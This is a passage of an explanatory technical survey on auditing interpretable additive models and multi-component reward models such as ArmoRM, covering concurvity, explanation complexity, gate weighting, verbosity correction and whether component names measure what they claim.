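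Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based methods are the most trustworthy. They ranked five methods on six properties, including accuracy, the number of features used and the ability to recover known curves, and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The two tree-based methods scored 12.5 and 13, splines 22 and plain logistic regression 25.5. The ranking weights every property equally, and Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the method that came first. The advice is still useful to a developer choosing a method, but an auditor usually gets one finished model and can't tell from its curves what another method would have found.

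### Terms that cancel each other out

Contradictory curves are possible because the data constrain only the sum of the curves. In the simplest case, a developer can add 5 to every value of one curve and subtract 5 from every value of another without changing any predictions. Developers can prevent this shift by requiring each curve to average zero, as Caruana and colleagues did.

That requirement doesn't solve a harder problem called concurvity. Concurvity occurs when some curve of one input can be matched, exactly or nearly, by a combination of curves of the other inputs. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, illustrate it with two inputs, one of which is the other without its sign. A medical version might use a patient's temperature. Let d be the number of degrees above or below 37 °C, so that it is 3 for a patient at 40 °C and −2 for a patient at 35 °C. Let s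 be the size of the difference, which is 3 and 2. Suppose that the true risk is one point for each degree away from normal. All three of these models predict it perfectly:

| Model | Curve for d | Curve for s | Patient at 40 °C | Patient at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat | +1 per degree | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B | +1 per degree away from zero | Flat | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| C | −2 per degree away from zero | +3 per degree | −6 + 9 = 3 | −4 + 6 = 2 |

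These models make the same prediction for every possible patient, so no accuracy test can tell them apart, but their curves are quite different. In model C, the curve for d makes an abnormal temperature look protective, much as asthma did in the pneumonia data. A doctor who deleted that curve as an obvious error would triple everyone's predicted risk from temperature, from 3 points to 9 for the patient at 40 °C. If temperatures are spread evenly around 37 °C, d and s are also uncorrelated, so an auditor who looked only for correlated inputs would find no warning.

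Real inputs rarely overlap exactly, but approximate overlap causes similar trouble. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which three inputs directly determined the outcome, then replaced one of them with a closely related input. The average prediction error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, which is about as much as each figure varied between training runs (0.01). A developer could easily have chosen the wrong set of inputs and then explained the outcome by one that had no direct effect on it. Correlated components in a reward model can similarly make its weights interchangeable.

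As a remedy, Siems and colleagues propose penalising correlation between the outputs of different terms during training, which discourages pairs of curves that duplicate or cancel each other. In their version of the example above, the correlation between the two terms fell from 0.92 to −0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. When two inputs were identical, the penalised model arbitrarily relied on one and ignored the other. When the inputs were only strongly correlated, it relied on the true cause more often.

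The penalty gives an auditor simpler curves but doesn't show that they are the right ones. Zhang, Martinelli and John add that two terms can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in more complicated ways. They recommend showing experts several models of similar accuracy. A doctor who saw models A, B and C together would know not to draw conclusions from the curve for d.

Anyone can still check the calculation, because Model C's score is exactly the sum of its two terms. The ambiguity matters once an auditor treats a curve as evidence about patients, or assumes that an expert can safely edit one curve without considering the other.

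### Which explanations are cheap to compute

People affected by a score often want to know things they can't read directly from its list of terms. A rejected applicant may ask which facts were enough to cause the rejection, or what would have to change to reverse it. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to compute answers to such questions for different additive models. A question is easy, in the paper's sense, if the computing time grows in reasonable proportion to the size of the model. It is hard if, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can avoid an extremely steep rise in computing time in the worst cases.

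Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose total score is zero or more. One applicant gets +3 for late payments, +1 for the age of their accounts and −1 for recent credit enquiries, for a total of 3. Across all possible applicants, the late-payment term ranges from −2 to 3, the account-age term from −1 to 1 and the enquiries term from −1 to 2. This applicant's late payments are enough to guarantee rejection, because the other two terms can only bring the total down to 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Changing only the late payments could reverse the decision, because the total could then fall to −2 + 1 − 1 = −2.

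Both answers required only the lowest and highest value of each term, so the difficulty depends on how easily someone can find those values. If an input can take only a short list of values, a computer can try them all, whatever kind of curve the model uses. A spline consists of simple polynomials, so ordinary calculus gives its extremes. If the curve is a neural network or a large set of trees and the input can take any value, finding the extremes can be hard even for a single term.

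| Question | Short list of input values, any curve | Continuous input, splines | Continuous input, neural networks or trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts guarantee this decision? | Cheap | Cheap | Hard |
| What is the fewest facts that would have to change to reverse it? | Cheap | Cheap | Hard |
| How much did each input contribute to the score? | Cheap | Cheap | Hard |
| How much did each input contribute to the yes-or-no decision? | Hard, unless the points are rounded | Hard | Hard |
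| Does this input ever change anyone's decision? | Hard | Cheap | Hard |

The contributions in the table are Shapley values, which average the effect of learning one input's value over every possible order of learning the inputs. For these values, Bassan and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent of each other.

The last column is consistent with the surgical model of Lee and colleagues, even though its small networks were easy to plot. A plot of 1,000 points is usually good enough to read, but it doesn't prove that nothing odd happens between them. The proofs of hardness rely on inputs with so many possible values that one number can encode a puzzle with many variables. An input stored in 30 binary digits has more than a billion possible values. Age in whole years has about a hundred, so the problem doesn't arise. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend sorting inputs into a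 limited number of ranges, as many developers already do and as Chen and colleagues did with their staircases.

A regulator might well ask the question in the last row about, for instance, an applicant's sex. If the curve for sex is flat, the answer is no. If it adds at most 0.1 points, the regulator can see at once that sex changes the score, but it changes a decision only when the other terms add up to just below the cut-off. With 22 other inputs and ten steps for each, there are 10²² combinations that might do so, and in the worst case no known method avoids an enormous search.

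Rounding helps with some of the other questions. Suppose each of 23 inputs contributes a whole number of points between −10 and 10. There may be 10²³ possible applicants, but they can have only 461 different totals, from −230 to 230. A computer can go through the inputs one by one, counting how many combinations lead to each total. That makes it practical to calculate each input's contribution to a decision, or the share of possible applicants with the same late payments who would also be rejected.

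These results support part of the case for additive models. For ordinary neural networks and sets of trees, the questions in the first three rows are hard even when every input has a short list of values. Splitting such a model into separate terms makes these questions easy to answer. But the results cover only models in which each term depends on a single input, and Bassan and colleagues leave terms with several inputs to future work. A reward model's helpfulness score depends on the entire prompt and response. An auditor can find a staircase's lowest and highest values by trying every input, but doing the same for the helpfulness score would require scoring every text that a policy could write.

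## How does a reward model turn named components into one score?

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 components and a gate, is useful for seeing how much of the calculation an auditor can follow, because Wang and colleagues published the trained model, its code and a list of its training data. In 2024 it scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, while a model with about 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. Newer models have since overtaken it. On the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2, Zhang, Shi and colleagues list ArmoRM at 66.5 and their own smaller model at 73.6. ArmoRM's structure still matters because later developers have copied it or tried to fix it.

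### From text to 19 scores

The feature extractor is Meta's Llama-3 8B language model. Wang and colleagues started with a copy that four of them and other researchers had already trained as an ordinary single-score reward model, and removed the layer that produced its score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. They froze this network, so later training didn't change the numbers it produces for a given prompt and response. The network had learned to compute them in order to predict overall preferences, before Wang and colleagues added separate scores for qualities such as honesty and safety.

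Linear regression is used to fit the 19 components. Each component's score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, with a separate set of weights for each component. The regression picks the weights that bring these scores as close as possible to recorded ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The whole layer has 19 × 4,096 = 77,824 weights, few enough for the regression to run on an ordinary processor.

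The ratings cover about 585,000 examples from eight datasets, but no dataset has all 19 kinds of rating, so the regression ignores any that an example lacks. In HelpSteer, 200 people in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 rated five qualities, which also included helpfulness. Wang and colleagues kept similar components separate because the judges had followed different instructions, so ArmoRM has two components for helpfulness. Five components concern computer code and only one concerns safety. A few, such as "overall quality", don't name a specific quality.

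### Correcting for verbosity and choosing the weights

Most of the components turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. Because the gate can't give negative weights, any mixture of these components would have favoured wordy responses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from every component before combining them:

r′ = r − λ × r_verbosity

Wang and colleagues chose a separate λ for each component so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback, r′ has no overall rank correlation with the verbosity score. The correction may not hold on other text. It also removes only what the model scores as verbosity, which may differ from word count.

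The gate then sets the weights. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and it takes as input the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins. A final step called a softmax turns its 19 outputs into positive weights that sum to one. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs while keeping everything else frozen. They used the same penalty for wrong predictions as ordinary reward models. The training data didn't specify the right weights for each prompt, so the gate learned whatever weights best predicted the preferred response. The gate has about 6.3 million parameters, some 80 times as many as the layer that computes the components.

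For example, suppose a model has three components, and λ is 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety and 1 for verbosity.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, component scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Response A, corrected | 0.8 − 0.21 = 0.59 | 0.6 − 0.14 = 0.46 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Response B, component scores | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Response B, corrected | 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51 | 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |

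For a request for a cake recipe, the gate might give weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05:

A: 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.554

B: 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.501

For a question about mixing cleaning products, it might give weights of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. If two responses had the same component scores as before, the order would reverse:

A: 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.463

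B: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.732

With the verbosity weight held at 0.05, A wins only if the helpfulness weight is above about 0.785. The correction reduces A's lead under the recipe weights from 0.185 to 0.053.

An auditor who reads only the gate's output would misunderstand how this model treats verbosity. The gate gives verbosity a weight of +0.05 for the recipe, but each corrected component also subtracts some verbosity. Multiplying everything out gives the net coefficients:

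score = 0.9 × helpfulness + 0.05 × safety − 0.28 × verbosity

For A, this is 0.72 + 0.03 − 0.196 = 0.554, as before. The net coefficients are the ones to read because they apply to the component scores the model outputs.

### Checking the calculation

The calculation claim covers every step up to the score that the policy receives. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the ArmoRM download page by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, includes a short script that checks most of these steps. The script scores a list of synonyms for "beautiful", multiplies the 19 component scores by their net coefficients, adds the results, and stops with an error if the sum differs from the model's own score by more than about 0.001.

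For this prompt, the largest coefficients by magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. Code complexity is an odd thing to weigh in a vocabulary question, but the arithmetic is correct. The script also couldn't detect a wrong name, because it keeps the 19 names in a separate list. If someone swapped "code-complexity" with "ultrafeedback-honesty" in that list, the sum would still match.

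The script takes the component scores from the model's output. A more thorough auditor would recompute them from the hidden state using the 77,824 published weights, and then recompute the hidden state from the text. None of these steps requires judgement, and any error would be easy to demonstrate. On this claim, ArmoRM is easier to check than the credit model, where a reader had to infer a missing constant from a discrepancy in the published figures.

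However, a developer may change the score before the policy receives it. While training the gate, Wang and colleagues multiplied the final scores by a scaling factor that started at 100, but the released score leaves this factor out. If a developer trains a policy on the recipe example with a drift penalty of 0.5, the gap of 0.053 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.053/0.5), or about 1.1, at the exact solution. If the developer first multiplies the scores by 100, the odds are multiplied by about 40,000. Scaling the scores therefore makes training favor A much more strongly, even though the ranking stays the same.

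Some training methods can change the ranking of responses. *CONCUR* (2026) concerns policies trained on several components, with fixed weights that the developer declares in advance. It describes an existing method, GDPO, that standardises each component within a group of responses to the same prompt before adding the components up. GDPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, so a small gap on one component can count as much as a large gap on another.

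Suppose the weights in the worked example are 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.35 for safety and 0.05 for verbosity. The corrected components give A a score of 0.515 and B a score of 0.600, so B wins. Now suppose each component is standardised across the group before weighting, and A and B are the only responses in the group. A leads by 0.08 on helpfulness and B leads by 0.38 on safety, but standardising gives the leader +1 and the other response −1 in both cases. Corrected verbosity is zero for both. A now scores 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 and B scores −0.25, so A wins with the same components and declared weights. An auditor therefore has to check the training code or its logs as well as the reward model.

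### What the structure guarantees

ArmoRM's structure rules out some behaviours without testing. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so a response can't change the weights that apply to it. Two responses to the same prompt with the same 19 component scores must get the same final score. And because the gate's weights are never negative, raising any component other than verbosity while the others stay fixed never lowers the final score. The credit model's non-negative α gave a similar guarantee.

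The gate sets the weights before the response begins, so it can't adjust them to what the response contains. If it gives safety a weight of 0.05 because a prompt looks harmless, the weight stays at 0.05 even when the response includes dangerous content the prompt didn't ask for. A drop in the safety score from 0.9 to 0 then lowers the overall score by only 0.045.

A further guarantee comes from linear algebra. Write h for the hidden state, w₁ to w₁₉ for the components' lists of weights, and w_v for the list that belongs to verbosity. Each component score is the product w·h, the sum described earlier. For a given prompt, the gate's weights g₁ to g₁₉ are constants, so the final score is

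g₁(w₁ − λ₁w_v)·h + … + g₁₉(w₁₉ − λ₁₉w_v)·h = u·h

where u collects all the constants into one list of 4,096 numbers. The score is thus a linear read-out of the hidden state along a single direction, u, and u is always a mixture of the 19 component vectors. The set of all such mixtures is the span of those vectors. The gate can move u around within the span but never out of it.

Changing the hidden state at right angles to the span therefore affects neither the components nor the final score, whatever the gate does. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, and helpfulness depended only on the first and safety only on the second. Hidden states of (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.6, 9.0) would then get the same score for every prompt. In ArmoRM the span has at most 19 dimensions, so the hidden state can change in at least 4,077 other dimensions without affecting the score.

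This helps an auditor trace unexpected influences. If adding a compliment to a response raises its score by 0.03, the whole increase must have come through the 19 components, and the breakdown shows which ones. But the protection is limited, because an ordinary single-score reward model is also a linear read-out of the hidden state, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the inside of reward models. Such a model's score depends on only one direction in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. The same is true of ArmoRM once the prompt has fixed u, but its direction is a mixture of named vectors.

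The guarantee doesn't cover which properties of the text change the hidden state. In the three-number example, it would still hold if the first number rose with bullet points or flattery as well as with real help, which might happen. The sodium term in the pneumonia model took a blood measurement as its input, whereas each term here takes the output of a 32-layer network that has processed the entire conversation.

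Nadaf's experiments show why it is hard to continue the additive breakdown into that network. The hidden state is the sum of the original word representations and the contributions of 64 parts, two in each layer, so the reward along any fixed direction splits exactly into 65 terms and a constant. To test whether the largest terms mattered most, Nadaf replaced each part's activity on a preferred response with its activity on the rejected response and measured how much the reward changed.

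The contributions of a reward model's parts add up to its score, but they don't show what would happen if one part changed. In Skywork, a single-score reward model, the last layer made the largest contribution on a helpfulness example, 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing a part of the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 points. Across the examples, the average rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, where +1 would mean that the two rankings matched. The test used only one preference pair for each of three categories, but Nadaf's explanation is plausible: later parts can compensate for one another, while a change in an early layer affects everything after it.

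### Later designs

Later developers have changed which parts of a reward model are named, when they are named, and whether the score has to be computed from them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* describes a concept bottleneck reward model (CB-RM), which learns its components and their weights together. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SMORM, which trains named components alongside an ordinary preference score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues name the parts of their model, SARM, only after training. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reward Model*, replace component scores with written comments.

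| Design | What has a name | When it gets the name | What developers train | Is the score a weighted sum of named parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 kinds of rating | Before training | Component layer, then gate | Yes |
| CB-RM | 10 concepts | Before training | Concept network and gate, together | Yes |
| SMORM | Attributes such as coherence | Before training | Feature extractor and all scores, together | Depends on the version |
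| SARM | Features of the hidden state | After training | Feature encoder, then earlier layers and weights | Yes, but some features have no name |
| Structural reward model | Five written comments | Before training | Five comment writers, then a single-score model | No |

#### Concepts and weights learned together

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* introduces CB-RM partly in response to ArmoRM. It objects that ArmoRM repeats some concepts, has uneven ratings across its datasets, and relies on a feature extractor that had already learned from the same preference data, and that Wang and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of individual components. CB-RM has ten concepts, including helpfulness, safety and readability, and GPT-4o judges which of two responses does better on each. The text representations come from Llama-2 7B, which can't have learned from UltraFeedback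 because Meta released the model before that dataset existed.

For each concept, CB-RM predicts an average score and a variance, so an auditor can see which predictions are uncertain. A second network reads the prompt and sets the weights, which may be negative, so verbosity can count against a response without a separate correction. However, ArmoRM's guarantee about the signs of the weights no longer holds. If the weight on safety is −0.2 for some prompt, making a response safer lowers its score, and an auditor would have to look for such prompts.

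The order of training can also affect what the component scores measure. ArmoRM trains its component layer only on ratings, then uses preference pairs to train only the gate. CB-RM trains on concept labels and preferences together, weighting them equally by default. Training can therefore shift a concept score to make the final prediction more accurate, and the score may pick up information that its name doesn't cover.

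#### Names beside the score

SMORM uses one feature extractor to produce both an ordinary preference score and a set of attribute scores, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training on both kinds of score adjusts the extractor. After training, a developer can use the preference score alone (SMORM-F), the average of the attribute scores (SMORM-L) or the average of those two numbers (SMORM-M).

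These versions give an auditor very different things to check. In SMORM-L, the score is an equally weighted sum of named components. In SMORM-F, the final calculation doesn't use the attributes, so deleting them would leave every score unchanged. The preference vector also doesn't have to lie in the span of the attribute vectors. In the three-number example, it could give weight to the third number, which the helpfulness and safety vectors don't use. Two responses with identical attribute scores could then get very different final scores.

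Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a theorem in support of SMORM-F:

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

Here c and ε are constants. The theorem's assumptions include that the hidden state is bounded and that attribute ratings tend to rise with the preference score. The paper concludes that, under those conditions, a high preference score ensures respectable quality on the attributes.

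The theorem supports less than that. If the hidden state is bounded, then for any c some ε makes the inequality true, so the result is informative only if ε is small. The inequality also sets a minimum only for the average of the component scores, so individual scores can fall below it. If c is 0.5, ε is 0.2 and the preference score is 1, the average must be at least 0.3. Scores of 0.1 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0.6 each for complexity and verbosity meet that requirement. A higher preference score raises the minimum average, but the response with the higher preference score may still have the lower average.

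Training the two together improves accuracy. In one comparison, the attribute average scored 79.9 on RewardBench after joint training and 66.0 when the attributes were trained alone. The attributes became better at predicting preferences, but this comparison doesn't test whether the "coherence" score became a better measure of coherence.

#### Names added afterwards

Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on about a billion tokens of ordinary text to turn the hidden state halfway through Llama-3 into features. For the 8B model, it has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response. They then froze the encoder, removed Llama-3's later layers, and trained the earlier layers and one weight per feature on preference pairs. The feature weights are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's.

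SARM's fixed weights make the effects of changing a feature's weight more predictable than in ArmoRM, where changing one component's weights generally affects every response. In SARM, the change can't affect any response for which that feature is inactive. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the weight of a safety-related feature. Scores for the safe responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for the other responses barely moved. But SARM's sum has only 192 places for features, so a change to the text that activates one feature may push another out.

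GPT-4o's names for the features don't always fit the passages they were based on. It named feature 60427 "Ethical considerations", although one of the passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature has a positive weight, so a stock closing line that activates it raises the response's score. Features that were rarely or never active in the passages have no names but can still have weights. A sum over named features may leave out part of the score, and an auditor should check how much.

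#### Written comments instead of scores

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to comment on a response's meaning, the people and things it mentions, its factual accuracy, its style, and its diversity and creativity. A reward model then takes the prompt, the response and all five comments and produces a single score, without using component scores or weights. An auditor can rerun the process, but if the commenting models sample words at random, as language models often do, the comments and the score may differ each time. Checking a past score would require the saved comments.

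Comments can still reveal mistakes that a score alone would not show. In the paper's illustration, the preferred response to a question about Apollo 11 says the mission's lunar samples weighed 382 kilograms, and the fact-checking model passes it. But the fact-checking model's comment on the rejected response gives the correct weight as 21.55 kilograms, "not 382 kg". Anyone who reads both comments can see that the model missed the error in the preferred response. The reward model scored that response higher despite the error, giving it 0.87 and the rejected response 0.43.

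A comment's effect on the score is much harder to determine. When Liu and colleagues removed the fact-checking comments, performance fell by 12% to 15% on three benchmarks. This is good evidence that the comments matter overall, but it doesn't show how much the words "Verification passed" contributed to the 0.87. An auditor could estimate that by changing the words to "Verification failed", keeping everything else the same, and scoring the response again.

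## Do the components measure what their names say?

Swapping the names of two ArmoRM components would leave every score unchanged, so correct arithmetic is no evidence that the names are right. Each name is a separate claim about what a component measures and needs its own evidence.

The concept of construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers measure qualities, such as anxiety, that they can't observe directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, credit Jacobs and Wallach with bringing the vocabulary into machine learning. Accurate prediction isn't enough to establish construct validity, since the hospital score that underestimated Black patients' needs predicted their costs quite well.

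### Two tests for a name

In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed checking measurements with a table of correlations called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A measure should correlate with other measures of the same quality and be distinct from measures of other qualities, as *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) explains.

The convergent test checks whether a component correlates with independent ratings of the quality in its name. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) quotes Campbell and Fiske's requirement that these correlations be "significantly different from zero and sufficiently large". "Sufficiently large" doesn't specify a threshold, so an auditor should set one before seeing the results. The discriminant test checks that the component doesn't track other qualities equally well.

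Suppose that people rate some responses for helpfulness and verbosity, that their two sets of ratings are almost unrelated, and that a reward model's components correlate with them as follows:

| | Human ratings of helpfulness | Human ratings of verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness component | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity component | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Both components pass a convergent test with a threshold of 0.5. The helpfulness component fails the discriminant test because it tracks wordiness almost as closely as it tracks helpfulness. An auditor who looked only at its convergent result of 0.60 would miss this.

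Some correlation between components is to be expected, since many qualities overlap. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which people rated 21,362 responses on five qualities. Their ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, which is unsurprising because a wrong answer is rarely much help. A fair test compares the correlation between two components with the correlation between human ratings of the same two qualities.

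By that standard, the strong correlation between most of ArmoRM's components and verbosity is a warning sign. ArmoRM learned to score verbosity from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which human ratings of helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.26. The component scores ArmoRM displays don't include the correction for verbosity.

Low correlations between components don't show that the components measure what their names say. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) presents a reward model that scores each step of a software agent's work on five qualities. It reports that all correlations between the five are below 0.47 and cites this as a sign that they are independent, but columns of random numbers would have even lower correlations. Training without the helpfulness score lowered the agent's performance on one benchmark by 6.9%, so the score is useful, but the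 drop doesn't show that it measures helpfulness.

An auditor can also run both tests by editing text. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked seven language models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the wording and should not have changed the verdict. Others changed the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, and human annotators confirmed that these edits should change the verdict. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the first kind of edit but changed it after only 31.9% of the second. A model that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

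These models were grading a single quality, so the figures may not apply to a reward model's components, but the method does. A truthfulness component's score should fall when someone replaces a correct date with a wrong one, and hold steady when someone rewords the sentence. Tests for bias towards length or formatting check only whether the score holds steady under irrelevant changes.

### Where a name gets its meaning

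A component fitted to ratings can measure, at best, whatever the raters recorded. ArmoRM's 19 components draw on several groups of raters who worked on different kinds of text:

| Dataset | Examples | Components |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
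| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | "Prometheus score" |
| Three smaller datasets | 30,400 | Overall quality, "judge-lm", more ratings of instruction following |

The name of ArmoRM's safety component leaves out much about the data behind it. BeaverTails labels each response as either safe or unsafe, which Wang and colleagues converted to 1 and 0. Nobody recorded degrees of safety, so a score of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any rater's judgement that a response was moderately safe. The dataset also includes offensive content by design, so when ArmoRM gives a safety score to advice about tax returns, it is extrapolating from quite different conversations. It likewise produces a code readability score for responses that contain no code.

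The instructions given to raters matter as much as the choice of text. When Wang, Dong and colleagues began collecting ratings for HelpSteer2, their raters barely agreed about coherence, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.17 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The guidelines had left unclear, among other things, whether coherence included consistency with earlier turns of the conversation. After the team clarified the guidelines, added reviews and removed about half of all annotations, agreement rose to 0.43, but a component trained on either the first or the last batch would have had the same name.

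Raters can also let an overall impression influence every individual mark, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for it in 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays. The models showed the effect when they gave all the marks for an essay in one reply, and asking for each mark separately halved it. A check with matched scoring scales found no credible evidence that the models were more prone to halo than trained human raters, although an early comparison had suggested they were at least as prone. For similar reasons, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language models grade one criterion at a time in its main runs.

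Fitting the ratings more closely won't remove a halo effect in them. If GPT-4 gives high honesty ratings to any response with general appeal, an honesty component that predicts those ratings perfectly will partly measure general appeal. An auditor therefore needs to see the rating instructions and know whether raters scored the different qualities together or separately.

### The concept bottleneck critique

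*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* makes several objections to ArmoRM. The easiest to answer is that ArmoRM repeats concepts. Its two helpfulness components, "helpsteer-helpfulness" and "ultrafeedback-helpfulness", reflect different raters and instructions, so keeping them separate is more honest than merging them, as long as readers see the full names.

The objection about uneven ratings is harder to answer. The honesty ratings come from UltraFeedback, which has eight times as many examples as BeaverTails, the source of the safety ratings. If a response's honesty and safety scores differ, the cause may be a real difference between honesty and safety or just a difference between the datasets.

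The feature extractor was previously trained on preference data to predict which response people like, so it may represent general likeability very clearly. A component can then predict honesty ratings fairly well from likeability, since likeable responses tend to be rated as honest too. A component that used this shortcut would do well on convergent tests with similar data, but a discriminant test might reveal the problem.

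The most serious objection is the lack of tests on individual components. An accurate final score doesn't show that the components measure what their names say, because a misnamed component can still improve that score through the gate. Wang and colleagues tested the final score on RewardBench, where Chen, Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of pairs. A component that only scored shorter responses higher would therefore look somewhat valid on this benchmark.

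*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* tests CB-RM's concepts directly by measuring how often the model's concept scores agree with GPT-4o's labels. Across five runs, agreement rose faster with labels chosen for their expected information than with randomly chosen labels. The accuracy of the final preference was about the same either way.

Replacing Llama-2 7B with Llama-3 8B, the base model of ArmoRM, made the extra concept labels almost useless. The newer model's hidden state already correlated strongly with the concepts. The paper suggests that Llama-3's original training may have included UltraFeedback. That's plausible, although a more capable model might also represent the concepts better without training on that dataset.

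### What agreement with a language model can show

GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing CB-RM, so concept accuracy measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o. The final preferences are not an independent check, because the developers computed them as a weighted sum of the same concept labels. If GPT-4o marked confident answers as more correct whether or not they were, CB-RM would learn the same bias, and its correctness score would still count as accurate. The final preferences would also tend to favor the confident response, so this evaluation could not reveal the error.

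Asking a second language model helps less than it might seem. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had language models judge whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised, using 7,793 examples with human judgements. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. An older model trained specifically for this task matched the human judgements better than either, with a correlation of 0.59, against 0.50 for the best language model.

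In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two language models may be nearly the same method, so their agreement is weak evidence of convergence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard because language models might share biases with the models they rate. Reliability also depends on the quality being judged. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found particular problems with judgements of safety and relevance, which it suggests may require specialist knowledge. GPT-4o's labels are still useful for qualities on which people have checked a sample of them.

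### Varying one quality at a time

HelpSteer2 allows a harder test. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on five qualities that match ArmoRM's HelpSteer components. It isn't on ArmoRM's list of training datasets, although HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback both took prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations.

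The auditor selects pairs of responses whose ratings differ by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others. The auditor then counts how often each component, not just the one named after that quality, gives the higher score to the response that people rated higher on it. A component that ignores the quality should agree with people about half the time.

Suppose 200 pairs of responses differ mainly in helpfulness. The helpfulness component ranks 62% of them correctly, and the coherence component ranks 75% correctly. The helpfulness component beats chance and would pass a convergent test with a low threshold, but the coherence score better predicts which response is more helpful. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points, so a gap of two or three points would be weak evidence that the components differ in accuracy.

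The human ratings limit which names this test can separate:

| Quality | Agreement between raters | Average rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 2.87 | |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

Verbosity and helpfulness are easy to separate. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that training a reward model to predict verbosity explicitly lets it distinguish wordiness from quality, and these ratings are well suited to checking that claim. Helpfulness is much harder to separate from correctness, because the correlation and spread of the ratings imply that a response's marks for the two typically differ by only about 0.4 points. Few pairs of responses will therefore differ clearly on one and little on the other. If ArmoRM's components for these qualities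 are also closely correlated, both names may be right, but a reader could learn little from the breakdown about which of the two raised the score.

Most responses score close to the maximum of 4 on coherence, so there are few large differences between scores, and some of those will be noise because raters often disagree. Agreement on helpfulness is high, but partly because Wang, Dong and colleagues dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

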